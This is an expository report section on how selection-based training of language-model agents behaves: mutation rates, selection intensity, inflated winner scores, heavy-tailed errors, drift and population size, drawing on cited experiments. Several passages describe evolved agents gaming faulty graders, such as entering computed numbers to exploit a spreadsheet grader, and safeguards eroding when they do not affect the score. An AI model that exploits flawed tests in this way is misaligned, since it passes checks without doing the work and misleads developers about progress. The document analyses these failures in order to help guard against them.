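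In most selection-based training, the program refills the population, so the equivalent of extinction would be a population that stops improving when the mutation rate is too low or keeps losing its gains when the rate is too high.

A developer might try to avoid choosing a mutation rate by letting the population evolve its own. Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, tested this with Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. They first ran populations at 15 fixed rates, from 0.00001 to 10 mutations per genome in each generation, with 50 runs per rate. After about 15,000 generations, fitness was highest at a rate of about 4.6. That rate includes any mutations that had no effect, so it can't be compared directly with the ln a rule.

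The researchers then let each program inherit its mutation rate, with occasional random changes. In populations that started at a rate of 10, the rate fell past the best value and ended far below it. In those that started at 0.001, the rate rose for a while but stayed at less than a hundredth of the best value. On a logarithmic scale, final fitness averaged 14.45 at the best fixed rate, compared with 4.61 in the populations that started high and 1.23 in those that started low.

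Low rates won because mutation does harm immediately, while its benefits come later. In 50 contests, Clune and colleagues set programs with the best long-term rate against otherwise identical programs that never mutated. The non-mutating programs won every time, in fewer than 40 generations, and then had no way to improve. Programs with rates of 1.0 and about 2.2 each also beat the best long-term rate in all 50 of their contests, but took up to 800 generations.

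On a simplified fitness landscape with no valleys, or only a narrow one, populations evolved mutation rates close to the best rate. When they had to cross a wide valley of low fitness to reach a better peak, the evolved rates fell by orders of magnitude, even though the best rate was higher there.

A further experiment identified waiting time as the reason. With a valley three steps wide, programs mutating at a quarter of the best rate took over in 24 of 250 contests. They took over in none when one of their rivals started on the far side of the valley, which removed the wait for the useful mutation.

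These results are relevant to training programs in which copies inherit their settings, as in Xu and colleagues' system. If mutation strength were one of those settings, selection might reduce it until the population could no longer adapt. There would also be fewer outliers, so a developer watching only for accidents might mistake the change for an improvement.

### Meltdown and frozen populations of language models

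Both extremes harmed Hintze's self-copying language models. In the largest experiment, Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 models at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations. Each model had about 10,000 weights, a tiny fraction of the number in a commercial model. At the highest rate, a copy differed from its parent in about one weight on average. At the lowest, only about one copy in 31 differed at all. The program chose parents by how well they played a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones.

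The models started at 50 per cent accuracy. At every mutation rate, those that could still reproduce improved to an average of 57 to 60 per cent and then stalled. Meanwhile, the share of models able to reproduce fell, and fell faster at higher mutation rates. At the highest rate, most populations died out.

Hintze identifies this as mutational meltdown, in which harmful mutations accumulate faster than selection can remove them. Eigen's threshold exists even in an infinite population, but meltdown can happen below it because a small population can also lose its fittest members by chance and may then be unable to recover what they carried.

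Twelve populations at the highest mutation rate avoided extinction because they stopped mutating. For 20 generations, every copy had exactly the same weights as its parent. Exact copying evolved independently in all 12 because it produces no fatally damaged offspring, which is also why the non-mutating programs won in Clune and colleagues' contests. These populations were stable, but they could no longer improve.

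Hintze then tried to prevent this by giving every exact copy a fitness of zero. All 80 populations in that follow-up, 20 at each mutation rate, died out. Some went through mutational meltdown, and others produced too few offspring that differed from their parents. Forcing a population to vary did not help when most of the mutations that had an effect were destructive.

Controlling where the mutations fell helped much more. In another experiment, a single line of models varied mainly in the part that played the game and otherwise copied itself accurately. It reached a perfect score after 107 steps. Developers can apply the same principle by allowing mutations only in the parts of an agent they want to improve and protecting permission checks and other safeguards from mutation.

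Anything that didn't affect selection tended to decay. One line of models carried 100 facts, such as the capital of France, while selection rewarded only accurate copying that used few resources. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts contained errors, and the model answered 84 of the 100 questions correctly. A safeguard that doesn't affect the score could erode in the same way.

Most selection-based training is less fragile than these populations. An outside program does the copying, so an agent can't lose the ability to be copied, and it can't turn mutation off unless it controls the relevant settings. Agents that rewrite their own code may have that control, so among them a sudden fall in the number of altered copies could be a warning sign, even if scores hold steady.

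Selection could also rescue a population from a high error rate. In a different run of 100 models, Hintze started with a model that copied itself exactly only 5.5 per cent of the time. In this run, the program rewarded models for leaving working offspring. In the first three generations, between 7 and 12 of the 100 models could reproduce. By the sixteenth generation, 92 per cent of copies were exact. Two mutations accounted for the improvement, and every model still able to reproduce had inherited both.

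An earlier run from the same starting model had instead rewarded fast copying, without checking whether the offspring worked. A mutant appeared that copied itself very quickly, but none of its copies could reproduce. In generation 17 it was chosen in 99 of the 100 parent draws, and in generation 18 the population died out. A lower mutation rate might have delayed the mutant, but once it existed, the rule for choosing parents made it the parent of almost the entire next generation.

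## Selection intensity, lost diversity and inflated scores

In one of Hintze's runs, a single mutant became the parent of almost a whole generation because it was the fastest copier. An agent can also take over because it was lucky in a test or found a fault in the scoring. Stronger selection raises the average score faster, but reduces diversity faster and relies more on the highest scores, which tend to contain the largest errors.

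### Intensity and the variance it uses up

The simplest way to choose parents is truncation selection, in which the program keeps a fixed share of the agents, those with the highest scores, and deletes the rest. If scores follow a normal distribution, the selection intensity is i = φ(x)/p, where p is the share kept, x is the cut-off in standard deviations above the mean, and φ(x) is the height of the normal curve at the cut-off. For the top quarter, x is 0.67 and φ(x) is 0.318, so the intensity is 0.318/0.25, or 1.27.

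The parents all come from one end of the distribution, so their scores vary less than the whole population's. Their variance is 1 − i(i − x) times the population's, or 24 per cent for the top quarter.

| Share of agents kept | Selection intensity | Variance left among the parents | Rounds for the best agent to fill a population of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.80 | 36% | 6.6 |
| A quarter | 1.27 | 24% | 3.3 |
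| A tenth | 1.75 | 17% | 2.0 |
| A hundredth | 2.67 | 10% | 1.0 |

The last column uses the formula ln N / ln(N/M), from the lecture slides *Evolutionary Computing*, for a program that keeps the best M of N agents. It leaves out mutation. The intensities assume a large population. In a population of eight, the best two average only 1.14 standard deviations above the expected mean, because eight draws seldom include an extreme score.

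Animal breeders predict the result of a round with the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

S is the parents' lead in points, which equals the selection intensity times the standard deviation. R is the part of that lead that reappears in the next generation. Heritability, h², is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences parents pass on.

In the eight-agent loop, S was 6.75 points. If half of the variance in scores came from luck with that round's tasks, h² would be 0.5, and the average would rise by only about 3.4 points even if the program made perfect copies. The shortfall appears in the last term of the Price equation, because the copies score lower than their parents did.

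Luck in the scores also slows the loss of diversity. The 24 per cent in the table applies to a fully heritable score. If h² is 0.5, keeping the top quarter of agents leaves about 62 per cent of the variance in true quality, because some mediocre agents are selected by luck.

### How fast one agent takes over

The computer scientist Günter Rudolph defines takeover time as the expected number of rounds it takes a single best agent to fill the population with its copies. Goldberg and Deb calculated it for tournament selection in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*. In this scheme, the program repeatedly draws s agents at random and copies the best one into the next round, until that round is full.

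An inferior agent wins a place only if all s agents in the tournament are inferior. If inferior agents make up a share Q of the population, their share in the next round is therefore Qˢ. Starting with one best agent among n, the takeover time is about

t = [ln n + ln(ln n)] / ln s

For 100 agents and tournaments of two, this gives (4.61 + 1.53)/0.693, or about nine rounds. Tournaments of ten reduce that to fewer than three rounds. In *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise*, Miller and Goldberg predict the strength of selection from order statistics, the expected values of ranked random draws. If scores are normally distributed, the best of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 above.

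The rule for deleting agents also affects selection intensity. Goldberg and Deb analysed Genitor, a program that adds one offspring at a time and always deletes the worst member. Even if it picked parents at random, the number of copies of the best agent would grow by a factor of about 2.7 while it produced one population's worth of offspring, compared with a factor of two in two-agent tournaments. When Genitor strongly favours high-ranking parents, the factor is about 7.4. Goldberg and Deb suspected that this rapid growth caused premature convergence, in which the population becomes uniform before it finds a good solution.

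In *Diversity Is All You Need (To Converge)*, Foxabbott ran 30 candidate solutions on a test problem with many local optima. With tournaments of ten and small mutations, the population collapsed into a local optimum within a few rounds. With tournaments of two and very large mutations, it stayed diverse but never improved. Tournaments of five with gradually shrinking mutations found the best solution. These three runs changed tournament size and mutation size together, but Foxabbott also tested many other combinations and found that only a narrow band worked.

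Takeover reduces the number of unusual agents but also spreads all of the winner's traits. If the best of 100 agents has a fault that the score doesn't detect, the fault can spread to the whole population in about nine rounds of two-agent tournaments. A developer who inspected the agents every ten rounds could miss the entire change.

### Why the winner's score is too high

A measured score is the sum of an agent's true quality and an error, such as luck in which tasks were chosen. Selecting for high scores therefore favours both high quality and lucky errors. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, an agent that scores D points above average has an expected quality only h²D above average, where h² is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences in true quality.

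The best of 100 normally distributed scores lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If half of the variance is error, half of that lead is due to error. In a population with a mean score of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, the winner would score about 85, but its expected score on a fresh set of tasks would be about 72.5. Selecting it is still useful, because 72.5 is well above 60, but a developer who treats 85 as the winner's true score will overestimate the progress.

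Short tests inflate the top score much more than long ones. Suppose that 100 identical agents each succeed at 60 per cent of tasks. On a test of 16 tasks, the best of them would score about 88 per cent by luck alone. On a test of 256 tasks, it would score about 68 per cent.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured score inflation in small Qwen language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions of its instruction, and the program adopted the best one if it beat the current version. The tasks were classifying questions, sorting bank customers' queries and solving school mathematics problems. A set of 600 items never used for selection gave a better estimate of true accuracy.

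With 16 selection items, the final instruction's score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on the separate items, depending on the model and task. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Hu and Tang fixed the design and hypotheses before the runs and repeated each of the four settings eight times.

The first rewrite often helped, but only 4 to 39 per cent of later rewrites improved on the current instruction. Selection under those conditions will often accept a harmful change. For instance, a change that lowers accuracy by one standard error of the test has about a 16 per cent chance of looking like an improvement. When it does, it appears on average to raise accuracy by half a standard error.

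The same problem affected GEPA, a program that evolves a pool of prompts. With 16 validation items, GEPA's scores showed a gain of 38.8 points on question classification, but the real gain was 19.2. On the bank queries, the scores showed a gain of 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2. More than doubling the search increased the overstatement on question classification from about 20 points to 26.5, as expected when the winner comes from a larger pool.

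### When errors have heavy tails

When errors are normally distributed, a very high score usually comes from both good quality and a moderately favorable error, because extreme values of either are rare. A heavy-tailed distribution produces extreme values much more often, since its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. If the errors are heavy-tailed and quality is not, a very high score is most likely due to a single very large error.

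The table gives the expected quality of agents with a given score, for two kinds of error with the same variance. One kind is heavy-tailed and follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. Quality is normally distributed, and all figures are in standard deviations of quality from the average.

| Score | Expected quality, normal error | Expected quality, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
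| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 0.5 |

With heavy-tailed errors, an agent that scores 3 is probably better than one that scores 8. About one agent in 2,000 would score 8 or more, compared with one in 130 million if the errors were normally distributed. The danger therefore grows with the number of agents the developer compares. In a large enough population, the top scorer probably has an extreme error and nearly average quality.

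Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove how the expected quality of selected candidates changes as the required score rises without limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the score's error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, expected quality falls back to the population average. If the error is independent and its tail is lighter than any exponential curve, expected quality rises without limit, provided that quality has no upper bound.

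If the errors depend on quality, selection can return a worse-than-average agent. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give an example of the strong form in which poor candidates tend to have larger errors. Selecting ever higher scores then drives expected quality to its minimum. A lighter tail speeds up the decline in this example, so checking only the tail would not be enough. They also show that if quality and error are both normal and quality varies more, quality keeps rising with the score, but the correlation between quality and score approaches zero among the top scorers. Small score differences between finalists are then weak evidence of which one is better.

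Some evidence suggests that the errors in current reward models are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues examined two of these models, which are neural networks that score a language model's text. The scores of 16,000 answers from a Llama model looked roughly normal, though the pattern was less clear for random text in one of the reward models. But other researchers had found that optimising small reward models too hard lowers true quality, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues therefore think the errors probably depend on quality.

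Agents' scores often have a fixed maximum, such as 100 per cent of tests passed, so their errors can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. A shortcut that passes every test without doing the work has much the same effect as a heavy-tailed error, because it can outweigh any real difference between agents.

Limiting the number of candidates offers some protection. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that for one class of heavy-tailed rewards, the gain from picking the best of n answers grows no faster than a power of log n, which rules out the severe form of the problem. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that picking the best of n can find a rare exploit only if one of the n answers contains it.

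Training over many rounds weakens this protection. Each batch of new variants is another chance for the exploit to appear, and once it does, selection can copy it into the whole population.

### The Resolution Hypothesis

*The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well selection identifies improvements in language-model agents. The study compared seven methods that leave the model's weights unchanged. Four evolve written material, such as prompts, skill instructions or stored memories, and three evolve the instructions, tools and code around the model. The tests used six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi-K3, and took more than 10 million model calls in 1,030 independent evolution runs.

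Its hypothesis is that these methods produce some better candidates but stall because noisy tests can't identify them. Resolution here means the smallest true improvement that a test can reliably distinguish from noise.

To find out whether better candidates exist, Zeng and colleagues generated 100 sets of skill instructions from ten training tasks in Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks. They then tried each set 16 times on each of ten other tasks. Picking the best-scoring set for each task gave an estimated success rate of 61.8 per cent, compared with an average of 49.2 per cent. Most of that gap came from picking the highest of many uncertain estimates. Simulations in which all 100 sets were equally good still reached 58.4 per cent. The remaining 3.4 points are evidence that the sets really differed. Under other statistical assumptions, this remainder was between 2.2 and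 6.4 points, and at the lowest value the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

The best single set succeeded in 57.5 per cent of attempts across all ten tasks, 8.3 points above the average. The best of 100 equally good sets could lead by that much through luck, because a success rate measured over 160 attempts can have a standard error of up to 4 points.

Zeng and colleagues then tested whether selection could find the better candidates. They used another 100 sets of instructions on 11 tasks, showed each selection method one or two attempts per set, and estimated true quality from the remaining attempts. Selection by test result picked the better of two sets 49.7 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Language models that judged the full record of an attempt were right 45 to 49 per cent of the time. Harmful sets made up 30.5 per cent of the pool but 62.1 per cent of those that selection by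 test result accepted. The 62.1 per cent figure is uncertain by more than 40 points either way, so it does not show that selection was worse than accepting sets at random.

A result near 50 per cent is less surprising given how little information each choice was based on. If one agent succeeds 60 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent, choosing between them after one attempt each, with ties broken at random, picks the better agent only 55 per cent of the time. Real training programs usually test candidates on more than one task.

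Another experiment used complete evolution runs that tested each candidate once on 18 tasks. Zeng and colleagues repeated the tests eight times for every version from runs of two methods, GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite. The scores recorded during evolution had risen by 6.9 to 9.0 points, but the change in the repeated tests was between +0.4 and −3.2 points. Almost all of the apparent progress therefore came from selecting candidates that had scored well by luck. Independent runs also diverged in true quality, reaching a standard deviation of about 2 to 5 points.

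This noise makes published comparisons unreliable too. In 171 results from nine papers, the new method beat its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. On Terminal-Bench, reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 23 runs of each method. With one run each, the best of four methods ranked first only 33 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance.

Some methods had nevertheless reported gains of 10 to 40 points. Zeng and colleagues traced most of these to faults in the tests. One spreadsheet grader treated every formula as an empty cell, so agents scored about 30 points more if they entered computed numbers instead. In a set of mathematics questions, one answer option ("a stronger result can be proven") was correct in all 85 questions where it appeared. Adding one sentence to the original prompt reproduced a median of 90 per cent of the reported gains.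 When the researchers repaired the tests, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

These faults act like heavy-tailed errors. A test too noisy to detect a 3-point improvement can still detect a shortcut worth 30 points. When the spreadsheet trick was worth that much, all eight SkillOpt-Lite runs with the smallest GPT model found it. After the repair, it was still worth about 6 points because the new grader couldn't evaluate some formulas, but only 2 of 12 newly evolved versions used it.

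Selection can find real improvements if they are large enough. On household tasks in a text-based simulation, two methods gained 16 to 32 points with two of the models, mainly because they let the agent remember more than its last two steps. On a question-answering test, better searching gave gains of 5 to 8 points that remained after the repair.

The direct tests of selection used only Terminal-Bench, and the study did not cover methods that change a model's weights. It also excluded programs that get the same score on every run, where noise affects selection much less. The results are therefore strongest for agents that evolve prompts or skills and are evaluated on a few noisy tests.

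### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to test each agent several times and average the scores. If half the variance in a single score is error, averaging four tests raises heritability from 0.5 to 0.8, and averaging 16 raises it to 0.94. But if the total number of tests is fixed, testing each agent more often means testing fewer agents. The table shows the winner's expected quality, in standard deviations of quality above the average agent, for a total of 400 tests, assuming normally distributed errors.

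| Agents and tests | Error variance equal to quality variance | Error variance nine times quality variance |
|---|---|---|
| 400 agents, 1 test each | 2.10 | 0.94 |
| 100 agents, 4 tests each | 2.24 | 1.39 |
| 25 agents, 16 tests each | 1.91 | 1.57 |

When the tests are very noisy, picking the best of 25 carefully tested agents gives a better winner than picking the best of 400 agents tested once. The smaller group also contains one-sixteenth as many new variants that might do something dangerous, so in this case it is better for both performance and safety. With less noise, cutting the group from 100 to 25 reduces performance somewhat.

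Zeng and colleagues tested each candidate in SkillOpt-Lite 16 times instead of once. The average final success rate rose from 61.4 to 64.4 per cent, and the best result from 64.8 to 72.7 per cent. When each candidate was tested only once, a lucky one would sometimes score 80 per cent and become the current version. Later candidates could not beat that inflated score, so evolution stalled within four rounds. A program that rescores every agent in each round, like the eight-agent loop, avoids keeping such a score but needs extra tests.

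Repeating tests removes only random errors. If a grader rewards a shortcut, more tests will more reliably identify the agents that use it. More precise scores can also speed the loss of safeguards that lower the score.

Another remedy is to require statistically significant evidence before accepting a change, which prevents some mistakes but rejects many real improvements. In Hu and Tang's question-classification runs with 16 items, a standard significance test reduced the final gain by 7.4 points for the smaller model and 12.3 for the larger one, compared with accepting any apparent improvement. Choosing a winner on half the items and confirming it on the other half did not help either. Averaged over all settings, it ended 1.6 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

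Detecting small improvements reliably takes many tests. Suppose one full test of an agent has a standard error of 4 points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true improvement of 3 points at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a developer would need about 28 full tests of each version, old and new. A simpler rule is to replace a model only if it scores far below the best, as Xu and colleagues' program does.

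A developer needs far fewer resources to correct the reported progress than to correct the selection itself. Hu and Tang scored the first and the latest instruction on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. This took a tenth of the resources used for the loop's own tests and removed the average bias, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

Weaker selection requires more time rather than more tests. Keeping the top half of the population instead of the top quarter lowers the selection intensity from 1.27 to 0.80, so the same improvement takes about 1.6 times as many rounds. If test errors are normally distributed, the share of the winners' lead that comes from luck stays the same. But the population keeps more of its diversity, and a lucky agent's descendants take about twice as long to take over, so there are more rounds of testing in which to discover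 that its score was inflated.

Weaker selection gives more protection against heavy-tailed errors, especially if the program copies agents by rank. In two-agent tournaments, even the most extreme outlier gets only about two copies per round. Under the exponential rule that Borghi and colleagues analysed, an agent whose score is 8 units too high is about 3,000 times as likely to be copied as an equally good agent with an accurate score. *Whether or Where?* (2026) reviews Best-of-Tails, a method for choosing among a model's answers. The method estimates how heavy the tail of the scores is and adjusts how cautiously it selects.

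Goldberg and Deb considered making selection weak enough that the population would rarely lose even the least noticeable useful traits, but thought this would probably be too slow to be practical. They saw more promise in starting with weak selection and gradually strengthening it, so that the population becomes uniform in its most noticeable traits first. Those traits then no longer add noise when the program compares agents on less noticeable ones.

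## Population size, luck and rare variants

How well selection works also depends on how many agents compete. In a small population, luck often outweighs small differences in score, so a slightly worse agent can displace a slightly better one. Selection follows the score more reliably in a large population. Larger populations also produce more altered copies, and therefore more of the rare changes that are very useful or very dangerous.

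### Drift

Suppose eight agents are equally good, and the program fills each of the eight places in the next round by copying a randomly chosen parent. Biologists call this the Wright–Fisher model. Each agent has about a 34 per cent chance, (7/8)⁸, of leaving no copies in the next round. Lines keep dying out until all eight agents descend from a single ancestor that was no better than the others.

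Drift is a change in the make-up of a population through luck. Diversity here means the chance that two randomly chosen members differ. In a population of N, drift removes an average of 1/N of diversity each round, which halves it in about 5 rounds among 8 agents and about 69 rounds among 100.

In 1962 the geneticist Motoo Kimura worked out how differences in fitness change the odds. If a new variant leaves 1 + s copies for every copy that another agent leaves, the chance that it takes over the whole population from a single copy is approximately

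P = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

For a variant with a 5 per cent disadvantage, s is −0.05. In a population of 8, P is (1 − e^0.1)/(1 − e^0.8), or about 9 per cent. In a population of 100, the denominator becomes 1 − e^10, and P falls to about 5 in a million.

A variant with no effect takes over a population of N agents with probability 1/N, or 12.5 per cent when N is 8. A population of 8 is only slightly better at removing a variant with a 5 per cent disadvantage than one with no effect. Useful variants also get lost. One with a 5 per cent advantage takes over a population of 8 in about 17 per cent of cases and a population of 100 in about 10 per cent. The chance stays near 10 per cent in larger populations because most losses happen early, while the variant has only a few copies.

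As a rule of thumb, selection reliably removes a variant only if it leaves fewer copies than the rest by more than about 1/N, which is 12.5 per cent for 8 agents and 1 per cent for 100. If the program keeps the top half of the agents and test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a variant that is on average 0.6 points worse than the rest leaves about 5 per cent fewer copies. A program that ranks its agents doesn't pick parents at random, but luck in the tests has a similar effect.

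### Effective population size

The number of agents can be a poor guide to how much luck matters. Biologists therefore use the effective population size, the size of the Wright–Fisher population that would lose diversity at the same rate. If the population stays at N members, and V is the variance in the number of places that each member fills in the next round, the effective size is

Nₑ = (N − 1)/V

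In the eight-agent loop, two agents fill no places, four fill one each and two fill two each. V is 0.5, so the effective size is 14. It exceeds eight because most agents stay where they are, which slows drift. If the two best agents filled all eight places, V would be 3 and the effective size would be 2.3.

The table shows the effect of stronger selection on 100 agents if their ranking in each round is mostly luck.

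| Share of agents kept | Places filled by each parent | Effective size |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 2 | 99 |
| A quarter | 4 | 33 |
| A tenth | 10 | 11 |

If copies inherit their parents' rank, the effective size is smaller still, because a winner's descendants keep winning.

Stronger selection on noisy scores can therefore make it easier for a bad variant to take over. With the effective size included, Kimura's formula becomes P = (1 − e^(−2sNₑ/N)) / (1 − e^(−2sNₑ)). When the program keeps the top half of 100 agents, the variant that is 0.6 points worse has about a 5 in a million chance of taking over. Keeping only the top tenth roughly doubles the variant's disadvantage in copies, but it also raises the chance of a takeover to about 2,000 in a million, because each lucky parent now fills ten places.

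A brief drop in population size also has a lasting effect. When the size varies between rounds, the long-run effective size is the harmonic mean of the sizes in each round, which gives most weight to the smallest values. A population of 100 that shrinks to four finalists in one round out of ten has an effective size of about 29.

### Muller's ratchet

Drift can also make a population steadily worse. The geneticist Hermann Muller pointed out that when every offspring has a single parent, a population that loses its last undamaged member usually can't produce another. Its least damaged members are then the best it has, until chance removes them too. Biologists call this Muller's ratchet, because the damage moves in only one direction.

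If each copy picks up an average of U harmful changes, and each change reduces the number of copies by a fraction c, the expected number of undamaged members is

n₀ = N × e^(−U/c)

With U = 0.1 and c = 0.05, about 13.5 per cent of the population is undamaged. That is about 1,350 members out of 10,000 and 14 out of 100, but only one out of eight, which bad luck could remove in any round. Milder damage makes the ratchet turn more easily, because selection removes it more slowly. With c = 0.02, the undamaged share drops to 0.7 per cent, less than one member in a population of 100. In both cases the mutation rate is far below the error threshold, which is 0.69 harmful changes per copy when the top half reproduces.

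A training program can stop the ratchet by saving old versions. When Xu and colleagues' program replaces a weak learner, it can copy from a current leader or from one of up to ten saved versions that match or beat the best current learner. But this protects only abilities that the score measures.

### Digital organisms in small and large populations

In *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations*, LaBar and Adami (2016) tested the effect of population size in Avida, the system of self-copying programs that Clune and colleagues also used. They evolved 100 populations at each of four sizes (10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000) for 250,000 generations. Each population started with a program of 15 instructions. Programs that evolved to perform logical operations, such as AND or NOT, could copy themselves faster.

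Forty-seven of the populations with ten members died out. In additional runs, only one of the 100 populations with twenty members died out, and none with thirty or more did. The extinct populations had evolved long programs, which made more errors per copy because every copied instruction had a 1 per cent chance of changing. Eventually none of their offspring could reproduce. When the researchers held the number of copying errors per program constant, no population of ten died out.

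The surviving populations of ten nevertheless evolved the most abilities, a median of four logical operations. The median was one in populations of 1,000 and 10,000, and zero in populations of 100. Small populations had kept many slightly harmful extra instructions, which later mutations could turn into something useful. In the largest populations, programs grew mainly through rare insertions that were immediately beneficial. Part of this contrast comes from how "slightly harmful" was defined: an insertion qualified if it reduced fitness by less than 1/N, where N is the population size. That threshold is 10 per cent in a population of ten but only 0.01 per cent in a population of 10,000.

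The median of four also leaves out the 47 extinct populations. The advantage of small populations depended on the kind of mutation. When deletions were nine times as common as insertions, only the largest populations evolved a median above zero. When insertions added only blank instructions, 2 of the 100 populations of ten individuals survived.

These results suggest that a small population isn't necessarily the cautious choice. Agents that rewrite their own code could also accumulate useless or slightly harmful code by luck, and later changes might make it useful or dangerous. But luck plays a larger role in Avida than in most training programs, because offspring in a full population replace members chosen regardless of fitness.

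### How soon a rare fault appears

If one altered copy in 1,000 has a certain harmful fault, the chance that at least one of n copies has it is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is about 1 per cent for 8 copies, 10 per cent for 100 and 99.995 per cent for 10,000. Rare improvements appear sooner in large populations for the same reason.

The chance that the fault appears depends on the total number of altered copies, which is members times rounds if the program alters every copy. Eight agents over 125 rounds and 100 agents over 10 rounds both produce 1,000 copies, so the fault has a 63 per cent chance of appearing in either run. A small population doesn't prevent rare faults if training lasts correspondingly longer.

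Whether the fault then spreads depends on how it affects the score. The table assumes that the fault arises once in 1,000 copies and that parents are drawn as in the Wright–Fisher model. The last three columns give the average wait for a faulty copy whose descendants will take over the population.

| Population size | Chance that the fault appears in a given round | Wait if it leaves 5% fewer copies | Wait if it has no effect | Wait if it leaves 5% more copies |
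|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1% | 1,500 rounds | 1,000 rounds | 720 rounds |
| 100 | 10% | 2 million rounds | 1,000 rounds | 105 rounds |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% | Practically forever | 1,000 rounds | 1 round |

Among eight agents, harmful behaviour's effect on the score only lengthens the wait by about half or shortens it by a little over a quarter, but in a population of 10,000 it decides the outcome. A large population is therefore safer if harmful behaviour lowers the score and more dangerous if it raises the score, as an exploit of a faulty grader would. If an exploit doubles an agent's number of copies, even a single exploiting agent has about an 80 per cent chance of leaving a lasting line of descendants.

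When the fault doesn't affect the score, population size doesn't change the wait for a faulty copy that will go on to take over, because a larger population produces more faulty copies but each is less likely to take over. The takeover itself is slower in a larger population, lasting about 15 rounds with 8 agents and about 200 with 100, so a short run with many agents may end before it is complete.

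Faulty agents can do harm even if they never take over the population. With a mutation rate of 0.001 and a 5 per cent disadvantage, mutation and selection balance when about 2 per cent of agents have the fault (0.001/0.05). In a population of 10,000, that is about 200 faulty agents acting at any time.

### More agents or more kinds of agent

Variety doesn't grow in proportion to the number of agents. Xu and colleagues compared 16 language-model learners with 8. The larger population tried about 1.8 times as many training configurations, but its best test score was only slightly higher, at 80.96 per cent against 79.36. They ran each size only once, so the difference in scores may be due to chance.

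*PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of partner variety separately from the number of partners. The researchers trained an agent to cooperate with partners designed by a language model, which first described different styles of play and then wrote a program for each. One test used *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks work together to make and serve soup. The training pool always contained eight partners, but the number of distinct ones ranged from one to eight, with copies filling the remaining places. The researchers repeated each setting five times with newly generated partners, then paired the trained agent with four scripted partners that were not in its training pool.

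Adding the fourth distinct partner raised the average reward by 34 per cent, after which the gains levelled off. With only one or two distinct partners, every trained agent failed completely with at least one new partner. With three or more, the average reward with the most difficult new partner rose clearly, to as much as 39. Since the pool size and training budget stayed the same, the improvement came from variety, not extra training. The plateau at four probably reflects how few roles the game has, and more complicated tasks may need more partners.

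Another comparison shows how little having more partners can achieve by itself. An agent trained with four PopGen partners earned an average of 121 points with new partners in *Overcooked*. One trained with 12 partners taken from different stages of four ordinary training runs earned 41, although results varied widely between runs. In a simpler game, two agents had to meet at one of four landmarks. When Teiletche and colleagues trained four agents separately, the four preferred an average of only 2.8 different landmarks, about the same as the 2.7 expected if each had chosen at random.

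PopGen's partners were fixed programs that didn't compete or reproduce, so the experiment didn't test how selection changes a population. It shows that training with varied partners can make an agent more reliable, and those partners don't have to be unchecked mutants.

### Population size in evolution strategies

Evolution strategies use a population in a different way. At each step, the program makes N temporary variants of one model by adding random noise to its weights. It scores them and then moves the model towards the variants that did well:

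θ_new = θ + (α/N) Σ Zᵢεᵢ

Here θ stands for the model's weights, εᵢ for the noise in variant i, and α for the step size. Zᵢ is the variant's score, in standard deviations above the average. The method discards each variant after scoring it.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, found that 30 variants per step were enough to train language models with billions of weights on an arithmetic puzzle. They said earlier work on much smaller models had used 10,000 or more. However, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, give a maximum of 1,440 for the best known of those earlier studies, so the difference may be smaller than it sounds.

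Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, varied the number directly. They trained three Qwen models on school mathematics problems, with these average rewards after 300 steps:

| Variants per step | 0.5 billion weights | 1.5 billion weights | 3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.442 | 0.828 | 0.890 |
| 16 | 0.494 | 0.839 | 0.900 |
| 32 | 0.525 | 0.845 | 0.900 |
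| 64 | 0.529 | 0.844 | 0.903 |

The smallest model needed about 32 variants, while 16 were nearly enough for the other two. With only eight variants, the smallest model's score fell from 0.478 after 100 steps to 0.442 after 300. Ba and colleagues suggest that larger models have more combinations of small changes that improve performance, so finding one takes fewer random attempts. The comparison is at equal numbers of steps, so the runs with 64 variants did eight times as much testing as those with eight.

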